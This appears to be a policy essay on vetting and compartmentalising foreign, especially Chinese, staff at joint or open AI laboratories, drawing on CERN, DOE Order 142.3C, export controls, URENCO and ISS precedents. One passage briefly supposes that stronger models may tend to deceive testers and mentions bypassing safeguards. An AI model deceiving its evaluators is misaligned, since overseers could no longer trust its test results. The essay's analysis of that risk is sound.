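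When CERN (2023) announced its vote to end cooperation with Russia, it gave the invasion of Ukraine as the reason and did not mention espionage. The decision is therefore not evidence that CERN's open staffing had let Russia steal anything.

Before the invasion of Ukraine, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia, including several hundred from JINR, worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Estimates of how many would be affected by the end of the collaboration fell as the deadline approached, probably because people were leaving or changing employers. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that CERN's estimate in September 2024 was about 500. By the end of November, fewer than 350 still belonged to Russian institutes, and most of them didn't live in Geneva, according to Bluewin's *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia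 and Belarus* (2024).

When CERN ended cooperation with Russian institutes, it left relations with Russian scientists at other institutes unaffected, according to the Council resolution quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. Physics Today reported that about 90 people had found affiliations in Europe or the United States and could stay. CERN and its experiments had helped them look, giving priority to people the machines depended on and to those who couldn't safely go home, some of whom had signed statements against the Russian government. Many of the others stood to lose their visas. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, but they could use CERN's data for another year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners also had to replace Russian contributions of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year to running costs and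 a planned 50 million francs' worth to upgrades.

This was coherent as a sanction on Russian institutions, but it would make little sense as a defence against spying. A physicist who moved from a Moscow institute to one in Hamburg could have continued the same work at CERN, even if the Russian state could still put pressure on them through their parents in Moscow.

Scientists disagreed about the break. Altmann and colleagues fear that some of those excluded will turn to military research, and say that many would refuse to return even if CERN invited them. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successor states, told Physics Today that relationships would resume after the war, which unlike the Cold War was "a hot war". Unlike CERN, the ITER fusion project in France still includes Russia, according to Euronews' *Europe has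 cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026).

CERN does no secret research, but that didn't protect its collaborations with Russia from politics. Similarly, if China attacked Taiwan, a Chinese engineer could lose her place in an open AI laboratory even if no one had ever suspected her of spying.

### Dubna and the limits of a peaceful charter

CERN kept its agreement with JINR because a June 2024 proposal to end it failed to win the necessary two-thirds majority in the Council. Many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed the proposal, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. The restrictions the Council imposed on JINR in March 2022 remain in force, as CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms. Existing work can continue only with scientists who were already involved, and the two organisations can't start new joint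 projects.

JINR's charter, like CERN's convention, commits it to peaceful research. In *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, the Ukrainian particle physicist Hryn'ova (2026) argues that this commitment means little in practice. JINR shares the town of Dubna with the Raduga design bureau, whose cruise missiles Russia has fired at Ukrainian cities. She writes that JINR has long cooperated with Raduga and other arms manufacturers in the town on training, research and infrastructure, and that this enabled rapid improvements in their weapons. Ukraine imposed sanctions on JINR in August 2025. When Ukraine's delegate to the CERN Council raised similar concerns in 2024, a CERN spokesman told Swissinfo that all of CERN's collaborations were peaceful and that relations with JINR were now symbolic.

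Hryn'ova relies on public research plans, official news and sanctions databases. These are good evidence of which organisations work together, but much weaker evidence that the cooperation improved a particular missile. Still, she identifies a weakness in the argument that open research contains nothing to steal. Researchers also leave with skills and practical experience, and a duty to publish results doesn't limit where they use those skills next. This would matter in AI, where an engineer who spends a few years helping to train very large models can learn a great deal that nobody has written down.

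### Which AI research could be open

Most frontier AI research would fall outside Directive 189. Private companies pay for much of it and keep their most valuable results secret, so it is closer to the proprietary research and industrial development that the directive excludes. A joint laboratory with public funding could qualify by promising to publish, but it would then be giving its training methods to everyone, including governments that had paid nothing. If its owners classified the methods instead, the engineer would need a clearance for the laboratory's main work, and only the rest could be open to her.

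AI safety research is the most promising candidate for open staffing, because a laboratory usually wants its rivals to use good safety methods. But some of these methods also make models more capable or more useful. For example, researchers developed training on human ratings partly for safety, and companies then used it to turn systems that only continued text into helpful assistants.

Evaluation, or testing what a model can do and how it behaves, would be partly open. The laboratory could publish its test methods and each model's scores. It would probably withhold detailed questions about making a pathogen and any reliable technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It might also withhold ordinary test questions, since future models could learn the answers in training.

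Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, so they generally need its weights. They can work openly on models whose weights anyone can download. An engineer in Beijing could join such a project without a clearance, and there would be no secret weights for her to copy.

The downloadable models may not be the ones that most need studying. A dangerous ability, or a tendency to deceive testers, may appear only in a stronger model, and a safety method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Safety researchers therefore often want a laboratory's most capable model before its release, with its safeguards switched off. An evaluator must be able to query it, and an interpretability researcher may need the weights. A researcher who publishes all her findings may therefore still need access to the laboratory's most sensitive material.

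This problem hardly arises at CERN, because a visiting physicist can't copy the collider and take it home.

Supporters of open staffing could reply that the engineer should work on older models, whose theft would do less harm, and publish her methods so that staff with clearances could try them on the newest ones. That might work well for a joint safety institute, but in a joint project to build frontier AI, the people who trained and tested the newest models would still need clearances.

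## The case for screening each person and grading access

A laboratory could let a Chinese engineer apply for any job, and vet her more thoroughly for jobs in which she could do more harm. If she wanted to study an old model that anyone can download, it might check only her identity and visa. If she wanted to work on the weights of the newest model, security officers would examine her finances, travel and contacts before she started, and keep watching for changes afterwards. They would ask some questions because of her nationality, but would base their decision on her contacts and conduct.

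Few people dispute that scrutiny should rise with potential harm. The ban that Congress passed in 2024 follows this principle, covering nuclear weapons sites but not most federal laboratories. People disagree about whether investigators can learn enough about one person to outweigh what her nationality suggests. Just Security argues that they can, and notes that the US government already grades its own posts by the damage their holders could do. The Energy Department has a detailed written procedure for foreigners who want access to unclassified work.

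### One applicant under Order 142.3C

Suppose the engineer applies for a research job at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which the statutory ban does not cover. Her application falls under Order 142.3C, the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), which took its present form on 31 March 2026. Under that order, she can get at most an access approval.

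The order treats the engineer as a national of a "country of risk", currently China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Belarus. The category includes anyone without US citizenship who was born in one of these countries, is a citizen of one, or works for or represents an organisation based in one. Under the deemed export rule, she could count as Canadian by settling in Toronto, but under the order her birthplace would still count, even if she had an American green card. The category would also include a Dutch physicist employed by a Beijing university. The order would not apply to either of them if they became US citizens, whatever ties they kept in China.

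The laboratory files a request stating which information and areas she would use, why she needs them and which government programme would benefit. She fills in a questionnaire, listing her jobs over the past ten years without gaps, her degrees, her patents, all her publications and co-authors, and the journals she has recently reviewed for. She gives contact details for her supervisor and, if her doctorate is less than ten years old, for her doctoral adviser. She must also disclose any money from the government of a country of risk in the past seven years, and any service, however long ago, in such a country's armed forces, intelligence agencies or security services. Finally, she must say whether any immediate relatives work for such a government.

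Most of these questions are about affiliation, and investigators can check many of the answers because papers and patents are public. A career spent at military universities would be hard to hide. The form reveals much less about how someone could pressure her. It has no questions about whether her parents live in China or whether she owns a flat there. She would have to report a father who works in a government ministry but not one who runs a noodle shop, though the security services could threaten either. The order doesn't require anyone to interview her.

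The department's counterintelligence office must then complete an indices check before she starts, and the order recommends allowing 45 days for it. In exceptional circumstances, a consultation with a counterintelligence officer can replace the check for a visitor, but not for someone taking a job. A local counterintelligence officer also advises the laboratory on every applicant from a country of risk, using a list of organisations that the department considers an intelligence risk. If the laboratory disagrees with the officer's assessment, the officer has no veto, and the head of the department's local field office decides. Further disagreements can take the case as high as an Under Secretary, one of the department's most senior officials.

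The laboratory must also compare her proposed work with the Science and Technology Risk Matrix, the department's guide to emerging technologies that it wants to protect but that classification and export controls don't cover. If the work isn't restricted, the laboratory's director can approve her, provided that the field office has delegated the power. If it is restricted, she needs an enhanced review:

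1. The field office must agree to proceed. Otherwise the application ends there.
2. The laboratory explains in writing how her access would benefit the United States.
3. Counterintelligence staff run a deeper background check with the intelligence agencies.
4. Senior programme officials at headquarters review the request, and an Under Secretary, or someone acting for one, makes the final decision.

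Her approval would last at most two years, or less if her visa expired sooner. A Dutch applicant with no Chinese ties could get four years for ordinary work and would not need an indices check. The shorter period partly answers the objection that a foreign government may put pressure on staff after they pass vetting. Investigators would review her again sooner, though they could detect the pressure only if it had left some trace. If relevant information emerges before then, the laboratory has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke her access. If it suspends her access, it has another 45 days to make a final decision.

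Once inside, she would have a host, an employee who answers for her conduct and knows the field well enough to understand what she is doing. As an employee she could herself host a Dutch visitor, but not one from China or any other country on the department's sensitive list. She could not directly supervise anyone with a security clearance without a waiver from a senior official. Only US citizens may approve access or use the database that records it. These rules partly address Dabbar's complaint about Chinese employees recommending visitors from China. She could still recommend a group, but an American would have to approve it and she could not host it.

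The order is a compromise between exclusion and individual judgement. Nationality, birthplace and employer determine how closely the department examines an applicant, but the decision is supposed to depend on what it finds. The order lists what the engineer must disclose but not which answers would disqualify her, so two laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about the same year of service in the Chinese army. Outsiders also can't tell whether the review is strict or a formality, because the order doesn't require the department to publish how many applicants it refuses.

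In August 2026 the Department of Energy revised or cancelled about 58 directives, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). The department's announcement, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), did not mention foreign access, and Order 142.3C appears to be unchanged. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, which lists the directives binding on that laboratory, records more than 30 changes on 18 August but still gives 2 April as the date Order 142.3C took effect there.

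### User facilities and international projects

Two exemptions would matter a great deal to a joint laboratory. The first covers the department's user facilities. A Chinese scientist who comes under a user agreement still needs the questionnaire and the indices check, but the laboratory doesn't have to compare her work with the matrix. These facilities include some of the department's supercomputers as well as its X-ray sources, so the exemption can cover commercially valuable work.

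The other is for international projects. If a country has formally joined a project that the department sponsors under an international agreement, its nationals don't have to go through the order's process to receive information that the project generates and the members have agreed to share. The order gives the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory as examples. Anyone who wants to enter the site must still go through the normal procedure.

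| What a Chinese citizen wants at a laboratory outside the weapons programme | Indices check before access | Comparison with the matrix | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job on unrestricted research | Yes | Yes | Field office, or the laboratory if it has delegated authority |
| A job on restricted research | Yes, with deeper vetting | Yes | Under Secretary or designee |
| Time at an exempt user facility | Yes | No | Field office, or the laboratory if it has delegated authority |
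| Agreed information from a project that China has formally joined | No | No | Outside the order |

If China and the United States set up an AI project on this model, the engineer could stay in Beijing and receive whatever the two governments had agreed to share without the department having to investigate her. She would need individual approval to come to California, though even that could become easier, because the department may issue blanket approvals for whole categories of restricted access under agreements between governments. An agreement could therefore replace much of the individual screening, which would then mainly control access to the site and to whatever the owners had not agreed to share.

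The exemption makes sense because there is little point in investigating whether a person will pass information to a government that is entitled to it. But it works best when project information is easy to separate from the laboratory's other information. That is probably possible in the neutrino experiment. It would be harder in an AI project if engineers brought methods from their previous employers, or if the shared model could produce information that nobody had agreed to share.

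### Whether the matrix restricts AI

*The Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026), from the Department of Energy, covers six fields: artificial intelligence, quantum technology, supercomputing, batteries, biotechnology and particle accelerators. It rates topics as green (no additional protection needed), yellow (on a watch list) or red (restricted). Only red topics trigger the enhanced review for people from countries of risk.

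Berkeley Lab's *Research Data Security* confirms that the public version leaves out the red topics. The engineer therefore can't look up whether her speciality is restricted. At Berkeley, a division director makes the first judgement and consults a specialist if necessary.

The public text still gives a fair idea of how the department classifies research. Basic research on algorithms is green if scientists would ordinarily publish it. An algorithm can become yellow if it suits a sensitive field and could bring commercially significant savings in training time, data or energy. The threshold for some other improvements is an "order of magnitude", but reviewers have to interpret the phrase themselves, and according to the matrix even a doubling could be ground-breaking in some areas. A topic normally turns red only when the technology is well developed. Research that trains a model on restricted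 data is itself restricted.

The matrix restricts some AI research, but it was not designed for frontier models. It protects economic competitiveness and deliberately leaves military uses of AI to other controls. It also classifies a model by the field in which it is used, so a model of battery materials follows the rules for batteries. A general-purpose model that can answer questions about all six fields doesn't fit easily into this scheme. Reviewers would probably rate it at least yellow, because a generative model counts as yellow if its output would be yellow in any of the fields.

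Safety work gets no special leniency. In the part on biology, scientific benchmarks for AI are green, but benchmarks for its risks are yellow, and so are safeguards against misuse that threatens national security. A Chinese citizen who wants to make models safer might therefore face more caution than one who wants to measure how good they are at science. This makes some sense, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen has to contain some knowledge of how to make one.

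A project can also become more sensitive while people are working on it. Under the guidance on batteries, project leaders should plan how staff from countries of risk could move elsewhere if this happens. A researcher might therefore lose her place because her project's success made the work more sensitive.

### Technology control plans and the test of contacts

The Energy Department's order doesn't cover AI companies, but the deemed export rule does. Chip makers, defence contractors and universities have long complied with that rule through technology control plans, which are written rules on which employees may use controlled technology and under what conditions. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

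A company first works out where its controlled technology is. It can then give most foreign employees what they need for their jobs, and apply for licences or put up barriers in the few places where they would otherwise be exposed to that technology. Screening is meant to catch people who might pass on what they are allowed to see. Just Security recommends such a plan for every leading AI company whose foreign staff might reach controlled information.

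The article's model for screening is section 126.18 of ITAR, the US arms export regulations. Under that section, nationality alone does not bar a person from defence technology. Certain transfers can go ahead if the employer relies on a clearance from the host government or screens its staff for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

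Section 126.18 is meant for foreign companies, governments and international organisations that already have American permission to receive the technology. A British aerospace company might use it for an employee born in Vietnam, but it would not help a company in California hire the engineer. The test could still be adapted for AI, and it would catch people whom a nationality rule misses, such as a Dutch citizen with a consulting business in Shenzhen.

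The test would also catch nearly every Chinese citizen. Read literally, "continuing contact" with Chinese nationals includes phoning a parent, and the regulation presumes that an employee with substantive contacts in China may divert technology there. To be more than a nationality ban, the test has to distinguish contacts that matter from those almost every emigrant has. The engineer's weekly call to her parents shouldn't count for much against her unless they are also arranging her meetings with a state-owned chip company. Making that distinction takes judgement, and the employer has to find out a good deal about her family.

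### Access to classified material

When the government clears its own citizens, it makes that judgement under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, in force since 2017. Under the directive's guideline on foreign influence, a relative abroad isn't an automatic bar. Officials consider which country is involved, what the relative does and how close the relationship is, and then judge whether the relationship creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. Deep and long-standing ties to the United States can count in the applicant's favour, but officials resolve any remaining doubt against her.

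These guidelines come closer to the principle of individual screening than anything in Order 142.3C, because they cover how officials should weigh what they find. But they are written as if the applicant already has a life in America. A US citizen who left Chengdu at ten can point to a career, a mortgage and two children in Ohio to offset concerns about her grandmother in China. An engineer who has just arrived from Beijing may be just as honest but has no comparable ties to point to.

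The United States ordinarily reserves security clearances for its citizens. The exception is the Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen with rare and necessary expertise see specified classified information for a particular piece of work. Under the rules for government contractors, it goes no higher than Secret, the middle of the three classification levels. Executive Order 12968, which Bill Clinton signed in 1995, also bars access to anything more sensitive than the United States would release to the person's own country, and requires that officials be able to investigate the previous ten years of the person's life.

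A Canadian could meet both conditions, but the engineer would find it nearly impossible, because the United States releases hardly any classified information to China and American investigators can't interview her neighbours in Beijing. Her citizenship would rule her out before anyone assessed her character.

A joint laboratory would remove one of these obstacles, because its owners would have agreed to release some of its secrets to China. But American officials would still need ten years of reliable information about people who had spent those years in China, and much of it would have to come from the Chinese government.

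### Tiers of vetting at AI companies

In July 2026 Khawam and Schnabel set out a graded scheme for AI companies in Just Security:

| What the employee can do | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and a search of government watch lists |
| Question unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear or hacking abilities | A review of substantive contacts |
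| Move the model weights or switch off a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, judgement under criteria adapted from the clearance guidelines, and continuous checks afterwards |

A task force is developing the Security Level 5 Standard to protect AI against the most capable states. Its vetting, monitoring and access controls similarly become stricter as access becomes more sensitive.

A graded scheme is attractive mainly because it reserves intrusive investigations, which cost money and drive some candidates away, for the few people who could do the most damage. The company then has a reason to keep that group small. Since the top tier depends on the job, it would also include Americans.

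Access tiers are less suited to protecting ideas. A company can list everyone who is able to copy its weights, but not everyone who might hear about a new training method over lunch. An employee in the lowest tier may learn the method without opening a restricted file. To prevent this, the company would have to vet more people thoroughly or stop them from talking to each other.

The middle tier has the same problem with contacts. Khawam and Schnabel want contacts and conduct to decide who gets access, but they don't say how many contacts in China are too many. Under their scheme, a cautious company could keep every Chinese citizen away from its unreleased models, and a company short of engineers could let nearly all of them in. The scheme also assumes that investigators can tell disloyal employees from loyal ones.

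### What Memorandum 11 promises

A company can examine a candidate's publications and phone her referees, but it can't order a search of intelligence records. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as shared intelligence about threats, joint exercises and better security at data centres.

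The memorandum's promise of vetting is weak. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, notes that the partnerships are voluntary, and the words "may include" would let the agencies form them without vetting anybody. The memorandum doesn't specify which employees the government would check, what records it would search or whether a company could overrule its advice, and it doesn't mention foreign staff.

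The deadline passed in early October. The agencies don't have to publish their partnerships, and both sides would have reasons to keep a vetting arrangement quiet, so the lack of an announcement is poor evidence that nothing has happened. Anthropic's recruitment from the US intelligence community shows only that one company was building its own capacity.

The administration's attitude to foreign researchers has shifted somewhat. Graham (2026) reports in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* that the White House promised in its August science strategy to attract and retain "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security. In the previous year's National Security Strategy, the administration had complained that global talent undercut American workers. The change in tone doesn't provide a way to vet foreign researchers, which a government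 that wants them in sensitive fields will need.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. It includes vetting designed for access to sensitive AI among the areas where companies and government should work together. Participants did not rate such vetting among their ten most important priorities, which included deterring theft by foreign states and building tamper-proof hardware for model weights.

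### Legal obstacles

Most of the leading American AI companies are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background reports that employers buy from outside investigators. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover, get her written permission and let her request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, according to Just Security. He argued that a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment of herself.

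Under the law, a real spy would learn from the report what investigators had noticed, but the law also protects people from mistakes. Many different Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet, and if an investigator confused an engineer with an army officer, the engineer would need to see the report to correct it.

Just Security proposes that the government do the sensitive part of the check, keep the information and give the company only a recommendation. Alternatively, Congress could override the state's procedural rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would make vetting easier, but a rejected candidate might never learn the reason, and under the first proposal the company might not know it either. An employer that received an unexplained warning about a Chinese engineer would have little reason to risk hiring her.

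Vetting also doesn't replace an export licence. Nationals of some partner countries can receive certain controlled technology without one, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. A company must apply separately for each person and include her résumé, which officials examine for signs that she might pass the technology on. They can attach conditions from the company's technology control plan to the licence. She must stay away from the controlled work while she waits. Officials do at least judge each person individually, which is manageable for a handful of specialists. A joint laboratory with several hundred Chinese staff would need several hundred applications, unless its founding agreement provided for something quicker.

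ITAR's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals without assessing them individually. An AI company can't always predict whether a model's answer will contain ordinary controlled technology, which the Commerce Department can license, or military technical data, which falls under ITAR. Chinese employees may therefore have to stay out of weapons-related tests, however well they have done in vetting.

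## The case for sharing results and dividing the work

Screening an engineer from Beijing makes less sense if her government owns half the laboratory and has a right to most of its secrets. If she described a new training method to Chinese officials, she would be telling them something they had paid for and would soon receive anyway.

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, propose a laboratory on roughly these terms in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). They would merge a leading AI company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would channel their AI investment into the merged lab until it was the best in the world.

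The case for sharing starts from the danger of a race for militarily decisive AI. The country that came second might be at the winner's mercy, and fear of this could lead it to attack before the race was over. Disarmament has little appeal, because the models that help armies will also cure diseases and create wealth. But a model is software, so the leader could let its rival catch up at once by giving it a copy. Each country, however, would suspect the other of sharing an inferior model and keeping a better one. A joint laboratory would remove this suspicion only if it stayed ahead of every other laboratory, since both governments would then know that they had the best models available.

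On this view it doesn't matter if staff talk. Goldstein and Salib observe that researchers in Silicon Valley pick up their competitors' ideas at house parties, which is bad for the companies. Between two countries that need to advance together, they write, "leaks are a feature". The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies. In an earlier essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they suggested an American and a Chinese chief executive, with equal control and equal shares of the profits for the two governments.

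The argument is strongest if the race is close. Goldstein and Salib compare it to a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot, and they accept that a runner who starts almost at the finish might reasonably run. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee on competition with China that Chinese frontier AI was generally thought to be about seven months behind, so at first most of the leaks would go from the American side to the Chinese side. American officials have little reason to share results if they consider that lead safe, but if they expect to lose it anyway, they might give it up in return for a guarantee against coming second.

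Neither government has proposed anything like this. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due by November. Ruberry's *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (2026) reports that Elon Musk had called for the two countries' laboratories to cooperate, but that experts thought a sweeping deal unlikely.

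### What a partner could still take or damage

Sharing results would end one kind of espionage, because neither partner would need to steal what it already owned. Several other risks would remain.

| What a member state's agents could do | Would sharing results remove the risk? |
|---|---|
| Take the laboratory's own models and methods | Yes, between the partners |
| Take secrets that a partner has kept out of the laboratory | No |
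| Take the host state's other secrets | No |
| Use what they learn in a parallel national programme | No, it makes this easier |
| Tamper with the shared model | No |
| Pass results to a third country | No |
| Recruit colleagues as informants | Partly, because they would need fewer |

If OpenAI and DeepSeek merged, Anthropic and Google would still have methods worth stealing. The merged laboratory's American staff would have friends at those companies, and some would later work there. If the laboratory encouraged its staff to mix, an intelligence officer posing as a researcher would have years of friendly contact with people worth recruiting.

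Safety work could bring some of the host state's secrets into the laboratory. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's networks to estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to them. Even a foreign inspector who came only to count the chips in a data centre could learn about its security systems. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on common safety procedures and ways of verifying claims about AI systems than on testing models or building shared infrastructure.

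The most serious difficulty for Goldstein and Salib is a parallel programme. China or the United States could run the joint laboratory in good faith, send its methods home and use them in a better-funded laboratory of its own. Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, is a mild precedent. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members had free access to all its inventions and technical data, but their armed forces set up separate satellite systems.

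Goldstein and Salib reply that the best models will probably need data centres too large to hide, and that the two countries could check on each other as the United States and Russia did under the New START nuclear treaty. They acknowledge that those checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Better methods also weaken their reply. If the computing power needed to match a given model keeps halving every eight months, a secret programme could match today's best model in two years with an eighth of the chips. It would still have to catch up with whatever the joint laboratory had built by then, but the laboratory's own methods would help it do so.

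The partners' interests align most closely on preventing leaks to third countries, since neither gains if Russia gets the model for free. But dividing the chips between two countries probably means keeping a full copy of the weights in each, so a thief would only have to steal the less secure copy.

These remaining risks are the reason for dividing the work as well as sharing the results. Dividing the work also partly answers the argument about pressure on families. If Chinese officials threatened the engineer's parents, she might give in, but she could hand over or alter only what she had access to. Governments have tried versions of this arrangement with uranium, spacecraft and nuclear weapons.

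### URENCO's closed technology

URENCO is a uranium enrichment company that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up under a treaty in 1970. Its gas centrifuges concentrate the form of uranium that reactors need, and the same machines can concentrate it further for bombs. The governments therefore classify the design, and have had reason to be strict since A. Q. Khan took centrifuge secrets to Pakistan in the 1970s.

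In the early 2000s the French company Areva wanted centrifuges to replace its ageing enrichment plant. URENCO put its centrifuge technology into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and URENCO and Areva each took half. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), ETC controls all the classified know-how for designing and making the centrifuges, while URENCO and Areva hold licences to use the technology in their own plants. The two companies continued to compete for customers.

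The four governments set these terms in a treaty they signed in July 2005, published as the UK government's *Cardiff Agreement* (2005). Each government must make sure that ETC's shareholders don't gain access to classified information merely by owning shares. Areva could therefore own half of ETC and enrich uranium with its machines without any right to see how ETC made them. A committee with one representative from each government decides questions of classification and any transfer of the technology outside the four countries, and its decisions must be unanimous. If secrets go missing in one country, its security agency must promptly tell the other three, investigate, and report what it has done to prevent it from happening again.

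The treaty also restricts parallel programmes. A member government may support commercial centrifuge research elsewhere only if it has first offered the project to ETC and ETC has declined. Even then, neither the government nor the two companies may use the results until they have offered them to ETC on fair terms. A joint AI laboratory could copy this rule, but it would be harder to enforce between rivals. URENCO's version also covers only research for commercial use.

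The three original governments similarly limited what URENCO could share when it planned a plant in the United States. Under an agreement published by the UK government (1990), URENCO could give its American joint venture only the classified and proprietary information it needed to get licences and prepare to build and run the plant.

URENCO shows that states can own a technology together without all of them having access to its design. The arrangement suits centrifuges because an operator can run one without knowing how to build it. Likewise, a customer can use a finished AI model over the internet without having the weights. But the engineer from Beijing wants to help design the next model, which is more like joining ETC's own engineers, and the treaty's rule about shareholders doesn't cover people who need the secrets for their work. The four governments were also close partners with little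 reason to fear sabotage by one another.

### Crew exchanges on the Space Station

The International Space Station is a harder test, because its two main partners are rivals. The partner governments' 1998 agreement requires them to exchange the technical data that both sides of a transfer consider necessary for their work, but doesn't require them to break their own export laws. Data about safety and about how the partners' equipment connects normally pass without restriction, but a partner can limit who sees detailed designs. American engineers who know how a Russian module docks with theirs don't need to know how a Russian factory made it.

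The separation is less complete for crews. NASA and Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, exchange seats, so Americans fly on Russian Soyuz craft and Russians fly on SpaceX's Crew Dragon. Russians who will fly on Dragon have to train on it, and they do some of this training at SpaceX's headquarters in Hawthorne, California, where the company also keeps hardware and documents that US arms export rules protect.

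In December 2025 Roscosmos removed the cosmonaut Oleg Artemyev from a Dragon flight less than three months before launch. Brezar's *Russia replaces cosmonaut after alleged security breach at SpaceX facility* (2025) says Russian media reported that he had photographed SpaceX engines and restricted documents with his phone and tried to take the pictures off the site. Meduza's *Veteran cosmonaut pulled from joint Russian–U.S. mission after allegedly photographing sensitive SpaceX* (2025) called the reports unconfirmed, and nobody has publicly confirmed them since. Roscosmos said only that he had moved to another job, and SpaceNews' *Roscosmos replaces cosmonaut on next Crew Dragon mission to ISS* says that NASA referred questions to Roscosmos.

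The motive is just as unclear. Georgy Trishkin, a Russian space analyst among the first to report the story, initially said it was hard to imagine an experienced cosmonaut making such a mistake by accident. He soon suggested that Artemyev might have wanted the pictures for an online translator or for posting later, and concluded that this was negligence rather than espionage. SpaceNews notes that the photographs would break the export rules either way. Artemyev left the cosmonaut corps on 24 July 2026 to pursue personal and political projects, according to RIA Novosti's *Артемьев и Корсаков покинули отряд космонавтов* (2026).

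If the reports are accurate, the barrier failed where the training area was close to the factory, and the suspect had already flown in space three times. Keeping phones out of the building would have helped more than another background check. The programme also coped well, as the partners could replace the suspect without settling what he had done or ending the exchange. Roscosmos sent another cosmonaut, Andrey Fedyaev, who returned to Earth in October 2026, according to Sputnik's *Crew Dragon Spacecraft With Russia's Fedyaev Onboard Returns to Earth* (2026). In July, an American had flown on a Soyuz with two Russians, according to Kazakov's *На Байконуре госкомиссия утвердила состав международной экспедиции на МКС* (2026).

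Dividing the work can also give each partner leverage over the others. Brezar recounts that in early 2022 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, repeatedly threatened to withdraw from the International Space Station and suggested that without Russia it might fall out of orbit uncontrolled. NASA played the threats down, and in July 2025 the two agencies agreed to keep operating the station until 2028. An AI laboratory that neither partner could run alone would be open to the same threat. Its owners might accept this because the arrangement would also stop either from seizing the laboratory.

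### Visits between nuclear weapons laboratories

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together directly in 1988, when each country let the other measure the force of one of its nuclear tests. Instruments close enough to record an explosion might also pick up something about the bomb. So the protocol that the two governments signed in 1990 let the country carrying out a test attach devices to the visitors' cables to block such signals, which left the visitors able to learn very little besides the size of the explosion.

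These contacts led to the first visits by scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore to Sarov and Snezhinsk, the closed cities where the Soviet Union designed its nuclear weapons, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration*. The laboratory directors exchanged visits in February 1992, and the Russians came first. CISAC's *A visit to Russia's secret nuclear labs*, by Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos at the time of the visits, describes how the elderly physicist Yuli Khariton, scientific leader of the Soviet bomb programme, waited in a cold wind to meet the Americans when they arrived two weeks later.

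The laboratories began with basic science, which both sides could discuss without describing a weapon. They then moved on to protecting nuclear materials and to the safety of warheads in accidents. In May 1992 Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, showed Russian visitors an armoured blanket that could stop bullets. More detailed exchanges needed legal authority. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*, the two governments provided it in an agreement on warhead safety and security that took effect in June 1995.

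One exchange shows how access could be limited to a small group, a particular task and fixed dates. For about three weeks in 1994, nine Russian weapons experts trained at Los Alamos on a mobile X-ray system for examining a damaged weapon in an emergency. Most of the training took place in a single technical area, though Americans had done such work for their own weapons there since the 1940s, according to *Russian/US nuclear weapons labs share NDT technologies for emergency response*. In December 1995 a Los Alamos team went to Sarov to hand over the equipment, which would make an accident with a Russian warhead less dangerous to everyone.

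The United States reasoned the same way during the Cold War. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s it shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the bombs.

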